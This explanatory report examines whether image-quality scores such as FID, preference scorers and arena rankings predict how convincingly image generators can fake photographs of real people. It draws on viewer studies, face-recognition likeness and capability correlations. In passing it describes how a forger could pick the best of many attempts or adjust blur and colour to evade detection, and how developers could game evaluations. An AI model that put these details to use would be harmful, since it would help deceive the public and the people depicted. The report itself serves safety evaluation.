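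Optimizing for a preference score can also reduce the control over the picture that a forger would want. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, about 64% of the images DanceFlux made for the altered prompts followed those prompts no better than its ordinary images did. DanceFlux, which was trained against a preference score, also made happy faces on request but did badly with angry, sad and fearful ones. Mannering and colleagues prompted a small model, PixArt-α, for "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, and the predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

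Preference training can also push a model towards photorealism. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a model whose images became too photorealistic during training, even when prompts asked for a cartoon. Its developers compared each new image with one from the original model and penalised the drift. Preference training therefore doesn't always produce glossy, artificial pictures, and a regulator can't tell from a rise in the score whether the model has moved towards photographs or away from them.

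### Do newer scorers and voting categories close the gap?

In fairness to preference scores, much of this evidence concerns older scorers. HPSv3 was trained on real photographs as well as generated images, and it predicts people's choices much better than its predecessors. Three of the studies above show where it has improved.

| Scorer | Rated the real photograph above a synthetic one | Rated the image that followed an altered prompt higher | Correlation with facial attractiveness |
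|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 42.7% | 76.2% | 0.30 |
| PickScore | 48.5% | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| HPSv2.1 | Not tested | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 58.3% | 38.1% | 0.52 |

HPSv3 picks out real photographs best of the three scorers tested, but it is not far above guessing. It is less biased towards attractive faces than HPSv2.1 or PickScore. However, it is the worst of the four on prompts that ask for unattractive qualities, and the only one that did worse than guessing. Becoming better at predicting human preferences seems to have made it less suitable for judging pictures that people dislike.

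The attractiveness bias, at least, may be fixable. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that attractiveness predicted. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09 with little change to the scores. The method corrects for one known bias, and a tester would have to find and measure each of the others in the same way.

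Leaderboards have responded differently, by adding categories. Arena divides its image prompts into seven, including portraits and "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery", which accounts for about 43% of prompts. The category only filters the prompts, so it doesn't give regulators a measure of photorealism. Voters still choose the image they prefer, and a cinematic picture can win because it is dramatic.

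The rankings suggest that filtering for photorealistic prompts changes little at the top. In February 2026, the top four models in the photorealistic category were one from OpenAI, two from Google and one from xAI, in that order. The overall ranking for that month, as reproduced in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), had the same developers in the same order, with ratings 6 to 12 points lower. Some similarity is inevitable because photorealistic prompts make up so much of the total. In April, Google and OpenAI shared the top four places in both the photorealistic category and Arena's portraits category, with Microsoft fifth and xAI sixth in each.

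New models also tend to improve in many areas at once. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* reports that the new model improved on its predecessor in every category, with a 91-point gain in text rendering. The model may well make better fake photographs too, but when all the ratings rise together, we can't tell from them whether a model has become more convincing or just more appealing.

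A more useful category would have voters pick the image that looks more like a real photograph. Mannering and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction would reduce the influence of taste but not remove it. The rating would still be relative, so a model could rank first even if viewers recognised nearly all its images as fakes.

A preference score also wouldn't measure likeness. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, Luo et al., 2025) compared eight systems on tasks collected from social media, many of which involved editing an uploaded picture. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator won the most comparisons. The judges were AI models whose verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human experts, but separate human ratings also put GPT-4o well ahead of a leading open model. However, a comparison of the people in the uploaded pictures and the results,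 using face-recognition software, found that GPT-4o was poor at preserving faces, which users had already complained about online. GPT-4o was therefore a weak tool for faking a photograph of a particular person from an uploaded picture.

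## How can convincing images of real people be measured directly?

A convincing fake photograph of a real person has to look like a real photograph and resemble that person. A model can achieve one without the other. Asked for a named senator in a hospital bed, it might produce a realistic picture of a stranger, or a good likeness with waxy skin. A tester therefore has to measure realism and likeness separately, then check how often both occur in the same image.

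### Real-or-fake tests

Stein and colleagues used the usual test of realism, in which people see a mixture of real photographs and generated images, one at a time, and say whether each is real or AI-generated. The result is the human error rate, which would be 50% if people guessed at random.

The error rate counts both fakes accepted as real and real photographs rejected as fake, but only the first kind of mistake helps a forger. Suppose viewers see 100 fakes and 100 real photographs and make 60 mistakes. The error rate is 30% whether they accepted 55 fakes and rejected 5 real photographs, or accepted 5 fakes and rejected 55 real photographs. A release decision needs the acceptance rate, the share of fakes that viewers take for real, which is 55% in the first case and 5% in the second.

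But the acceptance rate depends on how trusting the viewers are. Someone who answers "real" every time accepts even the worst fakes, so testers also need to know how the same viewers treat genuine photographs. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses both rates to separate how well people can tell two things apart from their general leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

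c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of fakes that viewers call fake, and F is the share of real photographs that they call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 when viewers can't tell fakes from photographs at all. An unbiased viewer gets about 69% of answers right when d′ is 1 and about 84% when it is 2. The response bias, c, is 0 for an unbiased viewer and positive for one who tends to answer "real".

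For a worked example, take an experiment by Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*. They showed 115 people a mixture of real photographs of celebrities and versions made with ChatGPT, which at the time passed requests for pictures to an image model called DALL·E. Viewers called about 32% of the fakes and 30% of the real photographs fake. Since z(0.32) is −0.47 and z(0.30) is −0.52,

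d′ = −0.47 − (−0.52) ≈ 0.05

c = −½ × (−0.47 − 0.52) ≈ 0.50

Viewers judged 68% of the fakes and 70% of the real photographs to be real. They could barely tell the two apart, and they leaned clearly towards answering "real".

### What viewers could detect in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Nightingale and Farid tested whether people could tell GAN-generated faces from real ones. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, about chance, and a second group given feedback on their answers reached only about 59%, according to Scientific American. The generated faces didn't depict real people, and someone using such a GAN couldn't normally request a particular person.

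Tests of newer generators have given very different results. In a web experiment reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026 and got 85% right. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o's image generator and Google's Imagen 3. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users judged a set of difficult images, including carefully chosen ones from Midjourney, and got only 54% right.

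*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US government analysts on portraits, full-body pictures and group scenes. The analysts had unlimited time and could zoom in. A team led by Alexis McGuire tested 169 people on 96 faces, as Lancaster University reports in *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*.

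| Study | Viewers | Fake images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | 110 | Invented strangers, ChatGPT with DALL·E | 43% |
| Kramer and colleagues | 115 | Celebrities, ChatGPT with DALL·E | 52% |
| Pavão | 165 | Hand-picked Midjourney images | 54% |
| Lancaster University | 169 | Faces from a GAN and a diffusion model | 58% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 32 analysts | People in varied scenes, several diffusion models | 72% |
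| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |

The gap between 43% and 85% is surprising because both experiments asked ChatGPT to imitate photographs from FFHQ, and Kim and Kim's fakes came from a newer image generator. However, Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, contrast, colour and blur of each fake to match the real photograph. Kim and Kim's participants relied most often on texture, a painting-like look and intuition, and those adjustments may have hidden some of the signs. Participants in the larger study also practised on four images with feedback, and many had come through social media to get a score, so they may have been unusually interested in the task.

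We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered most. But anyone can adjust blur and colour in free software, as Kramer and colleagues did, so a test that skips this step may understate what a forger could achieve. The newest fakes in these experiments date from July 2025, so none of the figures applies to ChatGPT Images 2.5 or the other generators available in late 2026.

A developer might want to replace the viewers with an AI model, which would be faster and cheaper. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models that can read pictures on 198 of the images from the larger study. The best, gpt-5.6-sol, got 92.8% right, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. But the models differed widely in how readily they called an image fake. Claude-fable-5 caught every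 fake but also called 23% of the real photographs fake, while llama-4-maverick caught only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o fakes. ChatGPT-4o's acceptance rate would therefore be 0% with Claude-fable-5 as the judge and 91% with llama-4-maverick, compared with about 20% for people using phones in the original study. Even a very accurate AI judge measures whether software can catch a fake, which is useful to a platform that screens uploads but doesn't show whether people would believe the image.

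### Training the viewers

Teaching people to look for visible flaws has been largely ineffective, according to *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), published in June in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers tried a different approach at the Australian National University. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Untrained viewers often take the symmetry and attractiveness as signs of a real person.

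The researchers didn't tell the 45 participants how to use these qualities. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes six blocks of 96 tasks in which participants saw a face, learned whether it was real or generated, and rated it on one of the qualities. Dawel and colleagues then tested them on new faces. Everyone improved, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants were close to perfect. A control group that took the test twice showed that practice alone didn't explain the gain, and an online replication also worked.

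The improvement is impressive, but all the fakes came from StyleGAN, a family of GANs. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the team does not yet know whether the training works on other generators. It may not work on diffusion models, which can copy the lopsided smile in an uploaded photograph.

Other training has produced smaller gains. The analysts tested by Kamali and colleagues became 9 percentage points more accurate after a 30-minute lesson on common flaws, mainly because they got better at recognising real photographs. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session improved accuracy by less than 4 points but made people worse at recognising real photographs.

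These results complicate a release threshold because the acceptance rate can change while the model stays the same. A panel of graduates from the ANU course might catch nearly every fake that the public would believe. Most people haven't taken such a course, so a test with ordinary viewers gives a better estimate of the danger.

### Does knowing the person help?

Kramer and colleagues used 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, to test whether knowing how a person's face should look helps viewers spot a fake. ChatGPT would not generate celebrities by name, so the researchers uploaded a photograph of each one without naming the person and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. Viewers saw the celebrity's name with each image and rated how familiar they already were with the face, from 1 to 7. The d′ values below are calculated from the study's estimates.

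| Familiarity with the celebrity | Fakes accepted as real | Real photographs accepted as real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (1) | 66% | 59% | −0.18 |
| Highest (7) | 71% | 79% | 0.25 |

Familiarity with a celebrity made people slightly better at telling real images from fake ones, but it also made them more willing to believe both. As a result, they detected slightly fewer fakes. The study's estimates only just support this drop, but there is no sign that familiarity protected people from being fooled. The researchers suggest that people who know a face have seen it in so many conditions that they tolerate small deviations.

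Comparison photographs helped more. When another 127 people saw each image between two photographs labelled as real, they accepted 44% of the fakes, down from 68%, but they also rejected more real photographs. In a further experiment, viewers saw three unlabelled images and were asked which, if any, was generated. When a fake was present, they picked it 33% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Looking up other pictures of the senator is therefore good advice, provided they are genuine.

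People know a celebrity's face differently from a sister's or a colleague's. A husband might notice that his wife's mole is on the wrong cheek, but a film fan might miss the same error in a picture of an actor. None of these experiments tested friends or relatives of the person pictured, so they provide little evidence about fakes meant to fool people who know a private person, such as a false picture sent to a school or an employer.

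### Measuring likeness with face recognition

Face-recognition software offers a direct measure of likeness. A trained network turns each face into a list of numbers, much as FID's feature extractor does for a whole image, but training pushes it to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and different lists to different people. A common distance between two lists, a and b, is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

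Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Real systems use lists of hundreds of numbers, but suppose each list had only two. If a real face is at (3, 4) and a fake of it is at (4, 3), the distance between them is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The distance from the real face to a stranger's face at (4, −3) is 1.

The software declares a match when the distance falls below a match threshold. The false-match rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly matches. Suppose a tester sets the threshold so that this rate is one in 1,000, then generates 1,000 portraits of a senator and finds that 400 match his photographs. Chance would account for about one of those matches, so the model can clearly reproduce his face. The tester should also check how often two genuine photographs of the senator match each other, because a strict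 threshold will reject some of those pairs too.

The false-match rate should come from strangers similar to the real person in age, sex and ancestry. A model asked for a 70-year-old senator will probably produce a man of about 70 even if it has not learned the senator's face, and that man will resemble the senator more than a random stranger would. Audits have found that recognition systems perform differently for different demographic groups, as Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) note in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. The same distance may therefore be strong evidence of likeness for one person and weak evidence for another.

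The choice of comparison photographs affects the result. If a user uploads a portrait and the model changes only the background, the face will match the upload almost perfectly. This is dangerous because it gives a forger a genuine face in a false scene, but the match doesn't show whether the model can turn the head or change the expression. Testing that requires other photographs of the person that weren't included in the request.

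Face recognition software and people can judge the same image differently because they rely on different evidence. The software is designed to work despite changes in lighting, hairstyle and image quality, so it can match a waxy portrait to a real person even though no one would believe the image is real. People use hair, clothes, posture and captions as well as the face. Voters might recognise a senator from a blurred side view in which the software can't find a face. A fake with accurate features but the wrong smile could match the senator in the software even if it looks wrong to his wife.

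Existing results hint that face-recognition software and human viewers can disagree. In the comparison by Ge, Luo and colleagues, ChatGPT's GPT-4o image generator scored poorly on preserving faces, as measured by face-recognition software. Yet viewers accepted 68% of the celebrity images that Kramer and colleagues made with ChatGPT. The tasks and the underlying image models differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer who relied only on face matching could miss fakes that people accept.

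In a test of likeness, researchers would show viewers an image of someone they know, without giving the name, and ask who it is. Kramer and colleagues gave the name in the question, so their viewers never had to recognise anyone. A fake image of a real person should count as a success only if viewers both take it for a photograph and recognise the person.

### Why averages understate the danger

A forger can keep the best of many attempts, so the earlier calculation for a 2% success rate matters here too. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

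1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 5% success rate, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or a 64% chance of at least one success.

| Success rate per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation needs a clear definition of success, because two models with the same average acceptance rate can produce very different sets of images. Suppose viewers accept each model's fakes 20% of the time. If every image from the first model fools 20% of viewers, a forger gains nothing by making more. If one in five images from the second model fools everyone and the rest fool no one, a forger who makes 20 images will almost certainly get at least one that fools everyone.

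Real generators can produce some images that are much more convincing than their average suggests. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), viewers correctly identified 76% of AI images on average, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%, so the most convincing one fooled 68% of the people who saw it.

The forger also has to recognise the convincing image. If only one of 20 attempts is convincing, picking at random would succeed only 5% of the time. Pavão's result suggests that selection works, since viewers scored only 54% on carefully chosen images, but he didn't test unselected images for comparison.

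Attempts aren't always independent, because some people are easier to fake than others. Suppose a model has a 10% success rate for celebrities and 0% for everyone else, and a tester uses equal numbers of both. The average is 5%, which suggests a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The true chance is 88% for a celebrity and zero for anyone else. A tester should therefore calculate the chance for each person before averaging, and report the results for the people who are easiest to fake.

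### How the test conditions change the result

Kim and Kim had each generator write its own prompt from a real photograph, so the researchers' skill at prompting did not affect the comparison. A test with one plain prompt measures what a casual user gets. A determined forger would revise the prompt, upload more photographs and correct mistakes through further edits.

While making their images, Kramer and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT seemed better at reproducing more famous people, but they didn't measure this. Good reference photographs should narrow this gap, so a test that prompts a model only with names could make it look safe for private people when it isn't.

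In a 2023 study of older GAN faces, people judged white AI faces to be human more often than real faces, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones*. Kramer and colleagues mention the overrepresentation of white faces in the training data as a likely cause. Images from newer generators still differ by race. Alvero and colleagues scored faces from 27 generators with software that predicts attractiveness, and white faces scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than Black faces on one measure, compared with 0.2 in real photographs. They didn't report real-or-fake results by group, but if untrained viewers take attractiveness as a sign that a person is real, the gap could affect which fakes they believe. Results from a test with mostly white faces therefore can't be assumed to apply to other groups.

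Accuracy in the large portrait study fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. People on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than people on phones, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Kramer and colleagues excluded phone users because very small images made the task "even more difficult (if not impossible)". Viewing time probably matters too, but these studies didn't vary it. Kim and Kim set no time limit, yet phone users spent about three seconds on each fake.

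In every real-or-fake test, people are told that some of the images are fake. They get no such warning on social media, and the radiologists described earlier noticed far fewer fakes before anyone had told them to look. The circumstances in which an image appears can also affect people's response more than how real it looks. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster appeared after a minor earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. An acceptance rate can't predict decisions like this, because stopping the trains was sensible even if staff doubted the picture, given how much worse it would have been to ignore a real collapse.

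Faces that look less realistic can still look more trustworthy. In the Lancaster study, people judged the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. But when a new group rated how trustworthy each face looked on a scale from 1 to 7, the diffusion faces scored 4.70, the GAN faces 4.36 and the real ones 4.03. A scammer choosing a profile picture may accept a slightly less realistic face if it looks more trustworthy.

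### How direct tests do as anchors

The table applies the six tests for an anchor to both measures.

| Test | Real-or-fake test | Face-recognition similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes for realism | Mostly passes for likeness, but people may disagree with the software |
| Absolute scale | Partly passes, because the result depends on the viewers and the images | Partly passes, if the software and comparison faces stay fixed |
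| Precision near the threshold | Can pass with enough viewers, people depicted and images | Can pass with enough people depicted and images |
| Worst case | Fails as an average, but can pass if testers look for the best fakes | The same |
| Resistance to gaming | Fails if the developer chooses the prompts and images | Fails for the same reason, and a developer could also train the model to avoid a match |
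| Availability before release | Passes | Passes |

Direct tests have their clearest advantage over FID, precision and preference scores in relevance. An acceptance rate of 30% also has a plain meaning, unlike an FID of 5, though it isn't a fixed property of the model. If the public gets better at spotting fakes, the same model should score lower because it is less able to deceive people. But a drop caused by a younger panel or larger screens would be an error.

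A harder problem is that developers can game the score. A developer who wants a low one can use dull prompts, leave out reference photographs and skip the final adjustments to blur and colour, and each choice would look innocent in a report. The worst-case test has the same weakness, since its result depends on how hard the tester tries to make a good fake.

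## Does any aggregate quality score predict misuse-relevant capability?

A quality score could predict a dangerous capability without measuring it. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Similarly, FID or a preference score might predict how convincingly a generator can fake images of a senator, even though neither measures likeness, because a better model might improve both the score and the fakes. If that link were reliable, a developer could set a release threshold on the score, which is easier to obtain, and skip the tests with viewers.

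### The common-cause argument

Developers improve image generators mostly by making them larger, training them on more and better images, and refining the training. These changes improve harmful images as well as harmless ones. A model that can render light on skin realistically can do so in an advertisement or a fake photograph, and a model that spells a shop sign correctly can also spell a forged letterhead. The same changes may therefore raise both quality scores and misuse-relevant capabilities.

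There is good evidence that generators have become better at both ordinary pictures and fakes, though it comes from two studies that addressed different questions. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) introduced the HEIM benchmark and used it to compare 26 generators. In the two model families that came in three sizes, the larger versions tended to beat the smaller ones on every human rating, including photorealism and aesthetics. Real photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5 for photorealism, and no generator scored above 3. Two years later, viewers tested by Kramer and colleagues accepted 68% of ChatGPT's celebrity fakes as real.

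In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) compared 35 open-weight generators, from early versions of Stable Diffusion to recent models. For each pair, they counted how often one generator's image got a higher preference score than the other's for the same prompt. A generator's average win rate had a rank correlation of 0.92 with its photorealism, as rated by an AI model. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.) This is surprisingly high, given that preference scores did little better than guessing when Fang and colleagues paired real photographs with synthetic ones. The wide range of models probably explains much of the correlation, since the oldest generators are worse at almost everything.

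*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on misuse. It tested 11 generators on 669 requests for images that would help someone do harm, such as fabricated records and imitation app screens. Three AI judges scored each image from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt, how fully it realised the harmful purpose, and how usable it would be for that purpose. Across the models' average scores, prompt match had a rank correlation of 0.96 with harm realised and 0.95 with usability. The generators refused only 2.45% of requests on average, so refusals obscured little of their capability.

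However, the study's design makes a high correlation almost inevitable. The quality score came from the same harmful requests and the same judges as the harm scores, and an image that closely follows a request for a false record will usually work well as a false record. A fairer test would take the quality score from ordinary prompts. The study also didn't measure likeness or whether viewers would mistake an image for a photograph.

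### How to test the argument

A proper test needs a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Some columns hold quality scores, such as FID and preference scores. Others hold the results of misuse tests, such as the share of fakes that viewers accept. The analysis has four steps:

1. Put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Reverse FID so that higher is better.
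2. Using only the quality columns, find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This is the first principal component, a common estimate of a general factor, meaning a single quantity that lies behind many different scores.
3. Calculate each model's score on that combination.
4. Rank the models by this general score and by each misuse test, and calculate the rank correlation between the two orders.

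In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks for language models measure safety or just general capability. If they measure capability, a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. The researchers calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, then compared it with the models' scores on a range of safety tests.

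The general factor accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the capability scores. To see where such a number comes from, suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With b tests, the first component then accounts for

share of variation = (1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.675, so the formula gives a share of (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or about 70%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the share would be 1/12, or about 8%. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a more recent analysis, found a stronger general factor among leading language models, which explained 79.4% of the variation.

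The most relevant result comes from tests of hazardous knowledge, which Ren and colleagues scored so that a higher number meant a safer model. The scores' correlations with general capability were −0.88 for biology, −0.86 for cybersecurity and −0.81 for chemistry. More capable models tended to know more that could help someone do harm, as the common-cause argument predicts.

Other safety tests gave different results. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 with general capability. Two of the three main bias tests had weak positive correlations with capability, and the third had a weak negative one. The researchers concluded that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which tests would follow capability, so each correlation has to be measured. The common-cause argument for image generators is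 of this kind, so it also needs to be checked by measurement.

One reason not to apply the hazardous-knowledge result directly to images is that its tests resembled some of the benchmarks behind the general score, since both tested knowledge. Faking a particular person's face may have much less in common with the landscapes, illustrations and product shots that make up a general image benchmark.

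The second is that the general factor may mostly reflect model size, a concern raised in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). That would make the general score less useful, because a developer already knows a model's size and training compute. Among the models whose compute was known or could be estimated, compute correlated at −0.91 with the biology safety score, slightly more strongly than the general score did. But it wouldn't refute the common-cause argument if the factor mostly reflected size, because size is one of the proposed causes.

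### What the image benchmarks show

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study of image generators. Several benchmarks report results for many models on many tests, but their makers used those results for other purposes.

HEIM's table is the easiest to reuse. It gives each model's win rate on aspects such as quality, which HEIM defines as whether images look like real photographs. The published win rates are enough to calculate how closely the quality ranking matches the rankings for other aspects.

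| Aspect | Rank correlation with photographic quality, 26 models |
|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of real people, places and things | 0.28 |
| Aesthetics | −0.06 |
| Avoiding inappropriate images | 0.00 |

With only 26 models, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked fourth for quality and last for avoiding inappropriate images, while DALL-E 2 ranked first for quality and also did well at avoiding them. The difference probably reflects safeguards and training data as well as capability. HEIM's knowledge prompts included 100 historical figures, but it scored how well each image matched its description and didn't compare faces to measure likeness.

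HEIM therefore gives little support for a strong general factor, but it isn't good evidence against one. Sixteen of the 26 models tested were versions of Stable Diffusion or built on it, so their abilities were probably similar. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and none was close to photorealistic.

Later benchmarks cover better models but don't settle the question either. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*, scored 14 models on ten qualities, including realism and toxicity, and calculated rank correlations between them. But they compared images from the same model, so the correlations don't show whether models that score higher on one quality also score higher on another. One model's most realistic images might follow their prompts less well than its other images, even if better models do better at both.

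*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on 56 detailed criteria. GPT Image 2 had the highest overall score, about 65, but that alone doesn't show whether a general factor lies behind the scores. The models differed most in creative generation and in real-world fidelity, which includes respecting physical and factual reality. All of them struggled with human anatomy, where even the best score was below 44. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that models with high overall scores weren't necessarily good at everything.

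GPT-4o's image generator had the highest overall score but preserved faces poorly. Ge and colleagues found that it was nearly perfect at rendering text. Its overall score would have been a fair indicator of the risk of forged receipts, but would have overstated the risk of fakes made from an uploaded portrait.

Even if someone did the full study and found a strong correlation between general quality and each misuse test, there would be three reasons not to base a threshold on it.

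### Dilution

Images relevant to misuse may make up a tiny share of a general test. Suppose a tester averages a preference score over 1,000 prompts, ten of which ask for a named person. If an update raises the score for those ten from 2 to 10, the average rises by only 10 × 8 / 1,000 = 0.08. A slight colour change that added 0.1 to every image's score would raise the average more.

FID has the same problem. As Chen emphasises, it depends only on the means and covariances of the features, so a change in a few images can affect the score only by moving those. Suppose there is one feature, and the real and generated images both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID is 0. An update then moves 1% of the generated images by two standard deviations, perhaps because portraits of named people now resemble them. The mean becomes 0.02 and the standard deviation about 1.0196, so

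distance = 0.02² + 0.0196² ≈ 0.0008

If an update instead moved every image by 0.1, perhaps by making the colours slightly warmer, the distance would be 0.1² = 0.01, about 13 times as large. The dangerous update would be easy to miss among harmless changes of this size. It would also raise FID slightly, so under the rule "restrict if FID falls below t" the model would look a little safer.

Real FID uses 2,048 features, so the exact numbers would differ. A tester could avoid dilution by using only prompts that ask for real people. That would require enough reference photographs of those people and a metric that responds to their faces, which would be close to testing likeness directly.

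### Restricted range

A correlation across all models can be much stronger than the correlation among the models that a developer needs to compare. If r is the correlation across the whole range and u is the spread of quality scores in a narrower group, as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the relationship is linear and that models scatter around the line equally at every level of quality. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, r′ is only about 0.53, because the scatter is as large as before but the differences in quality are much smaller.

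Suppose we pick two models at random and guess that the one with the higher quality score is also more capable of misuse-relevant tasks. If both measures follow bell curves, we would be right about 86% of the time if the correlation between them were 0.9, but only 68% if it were 0.53. Choosing at random would be right 50% of the time.

Wide ranges of scores help explain the strong correlations above. The language models that Ren and colleagues compared had general scores from −7.56, for a chat model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85. The two best-known large models in their published examples, versions of Llama 3 and Mixtral, were only 0.27 apart. Either is easy to tell from the smallest model, but a developer deciding whether to release a leading model needs to tell apart models like these two.

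The image results weaken in the same way. Among the four generators in *FVH-Bench* that best matched their prompts, the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.4 for harm realised and from 0.95 to 0.4 for usability. Four models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but individual comparisons lower in the ranking also show the problem.

| Generator | Match to the prompt (1 to 5) | Images scoring above 4 for harm realised |
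|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 4.09 | 38% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 4.06 | 59% |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 4.01 | 25% |

These three models matched their prompts almost equally well, but Seedream 4.5 was more than twice as likely as Nano Banana to produce an image that scored above 4 for harm. A developer who restricted any model with a match score above 4.07 would restrict Seedream 5.0 Lite but not the more harmful Seedream 4.5.

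Gushchin and colleagues found something similar when they looked at how well software could detect images from seven of the stronger open-weight generators. In the table below, a detection score of 0.5 means the detectors were guessing, and 1 means they separated real and generated images perfectly.

| Generator | Average win rate on preference scores | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-I1-Full | 81% | 0.83 |
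| Kandinsky-5 | 68% | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large-Turbo | 54% | 0.93 |

Of the seven generators, the one with the lowest win rate was also the easiest to detect, as the common-cause argument predicts. But Kandinsky-5, the hardest to detect, ranked fourth by win rate. HiDream, which ranked first, was fairly easy to detect. Gushchin and colleagues conclude that preference-based quality isn't a direct proxy for how hard images are to detect. The detectors were programs, so these results don't show which generator would fool the most people.

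### Specialisation

The common-cause argument applies best to general-purpose models, whose developers try to improve everything at once. But anyone can adapt an open-weight model to do one thing well. A version adapted to one person may become much better at generating that person's face while its other images stay about the same. Its general scores would then be nearly identical to the original model's, even though it would be much more dangerous to that person.

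In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants intended to produce images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of 2,083 variants examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Many appeared to be meant for sexual images, and the targets ranged from global celebrities to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

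For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images with these variants, so the counts don't show how good the likenesses were. The counts also exclude privately shared variants. But the number of downloads suggests that many users wanted a specialised model. Nobody could have predicted from the original models' general quality scores how many variants would follow or whom they would target.

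Specialised models could produce convincing faces even before general-purpose generators could. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how well people detect fake faces. In one, viewers did no better than guessing with faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes only portraits when trained on portraits. It would fail a general benchmark completely, because it can't follow a written prompt for a street scene or a bowl of fruit. Its faces were realistic, but they were normally of strangers rather than of a particular person someone might want to imitate.

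The history of these variants also gives the common-cause argument some support. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight model with better image quality than earlier ones. By the end of the year, 29% of the Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined were intended to depict identifiable people, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants. A better general model seems to have led to more specialised misuse. But Flux was also easier to customise, which a quality score doesn't measure, and the researchers think easy customisation was the main reason for the growth.

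### Between generations and among current leading models

The common-cause argument works fairly well for comparing one generation of models with the next. Today's leading generators are better than those of 2022 at photorealism, rendering text and following complicated prompts, and most kinds of image misuse need at least one of these abilities. If a new general-purpose model does much better than its predecessor on many quality scores, its developer should expect it to be better at some harmful tasks too, and could treat the improvement as a reason to test for them directly.

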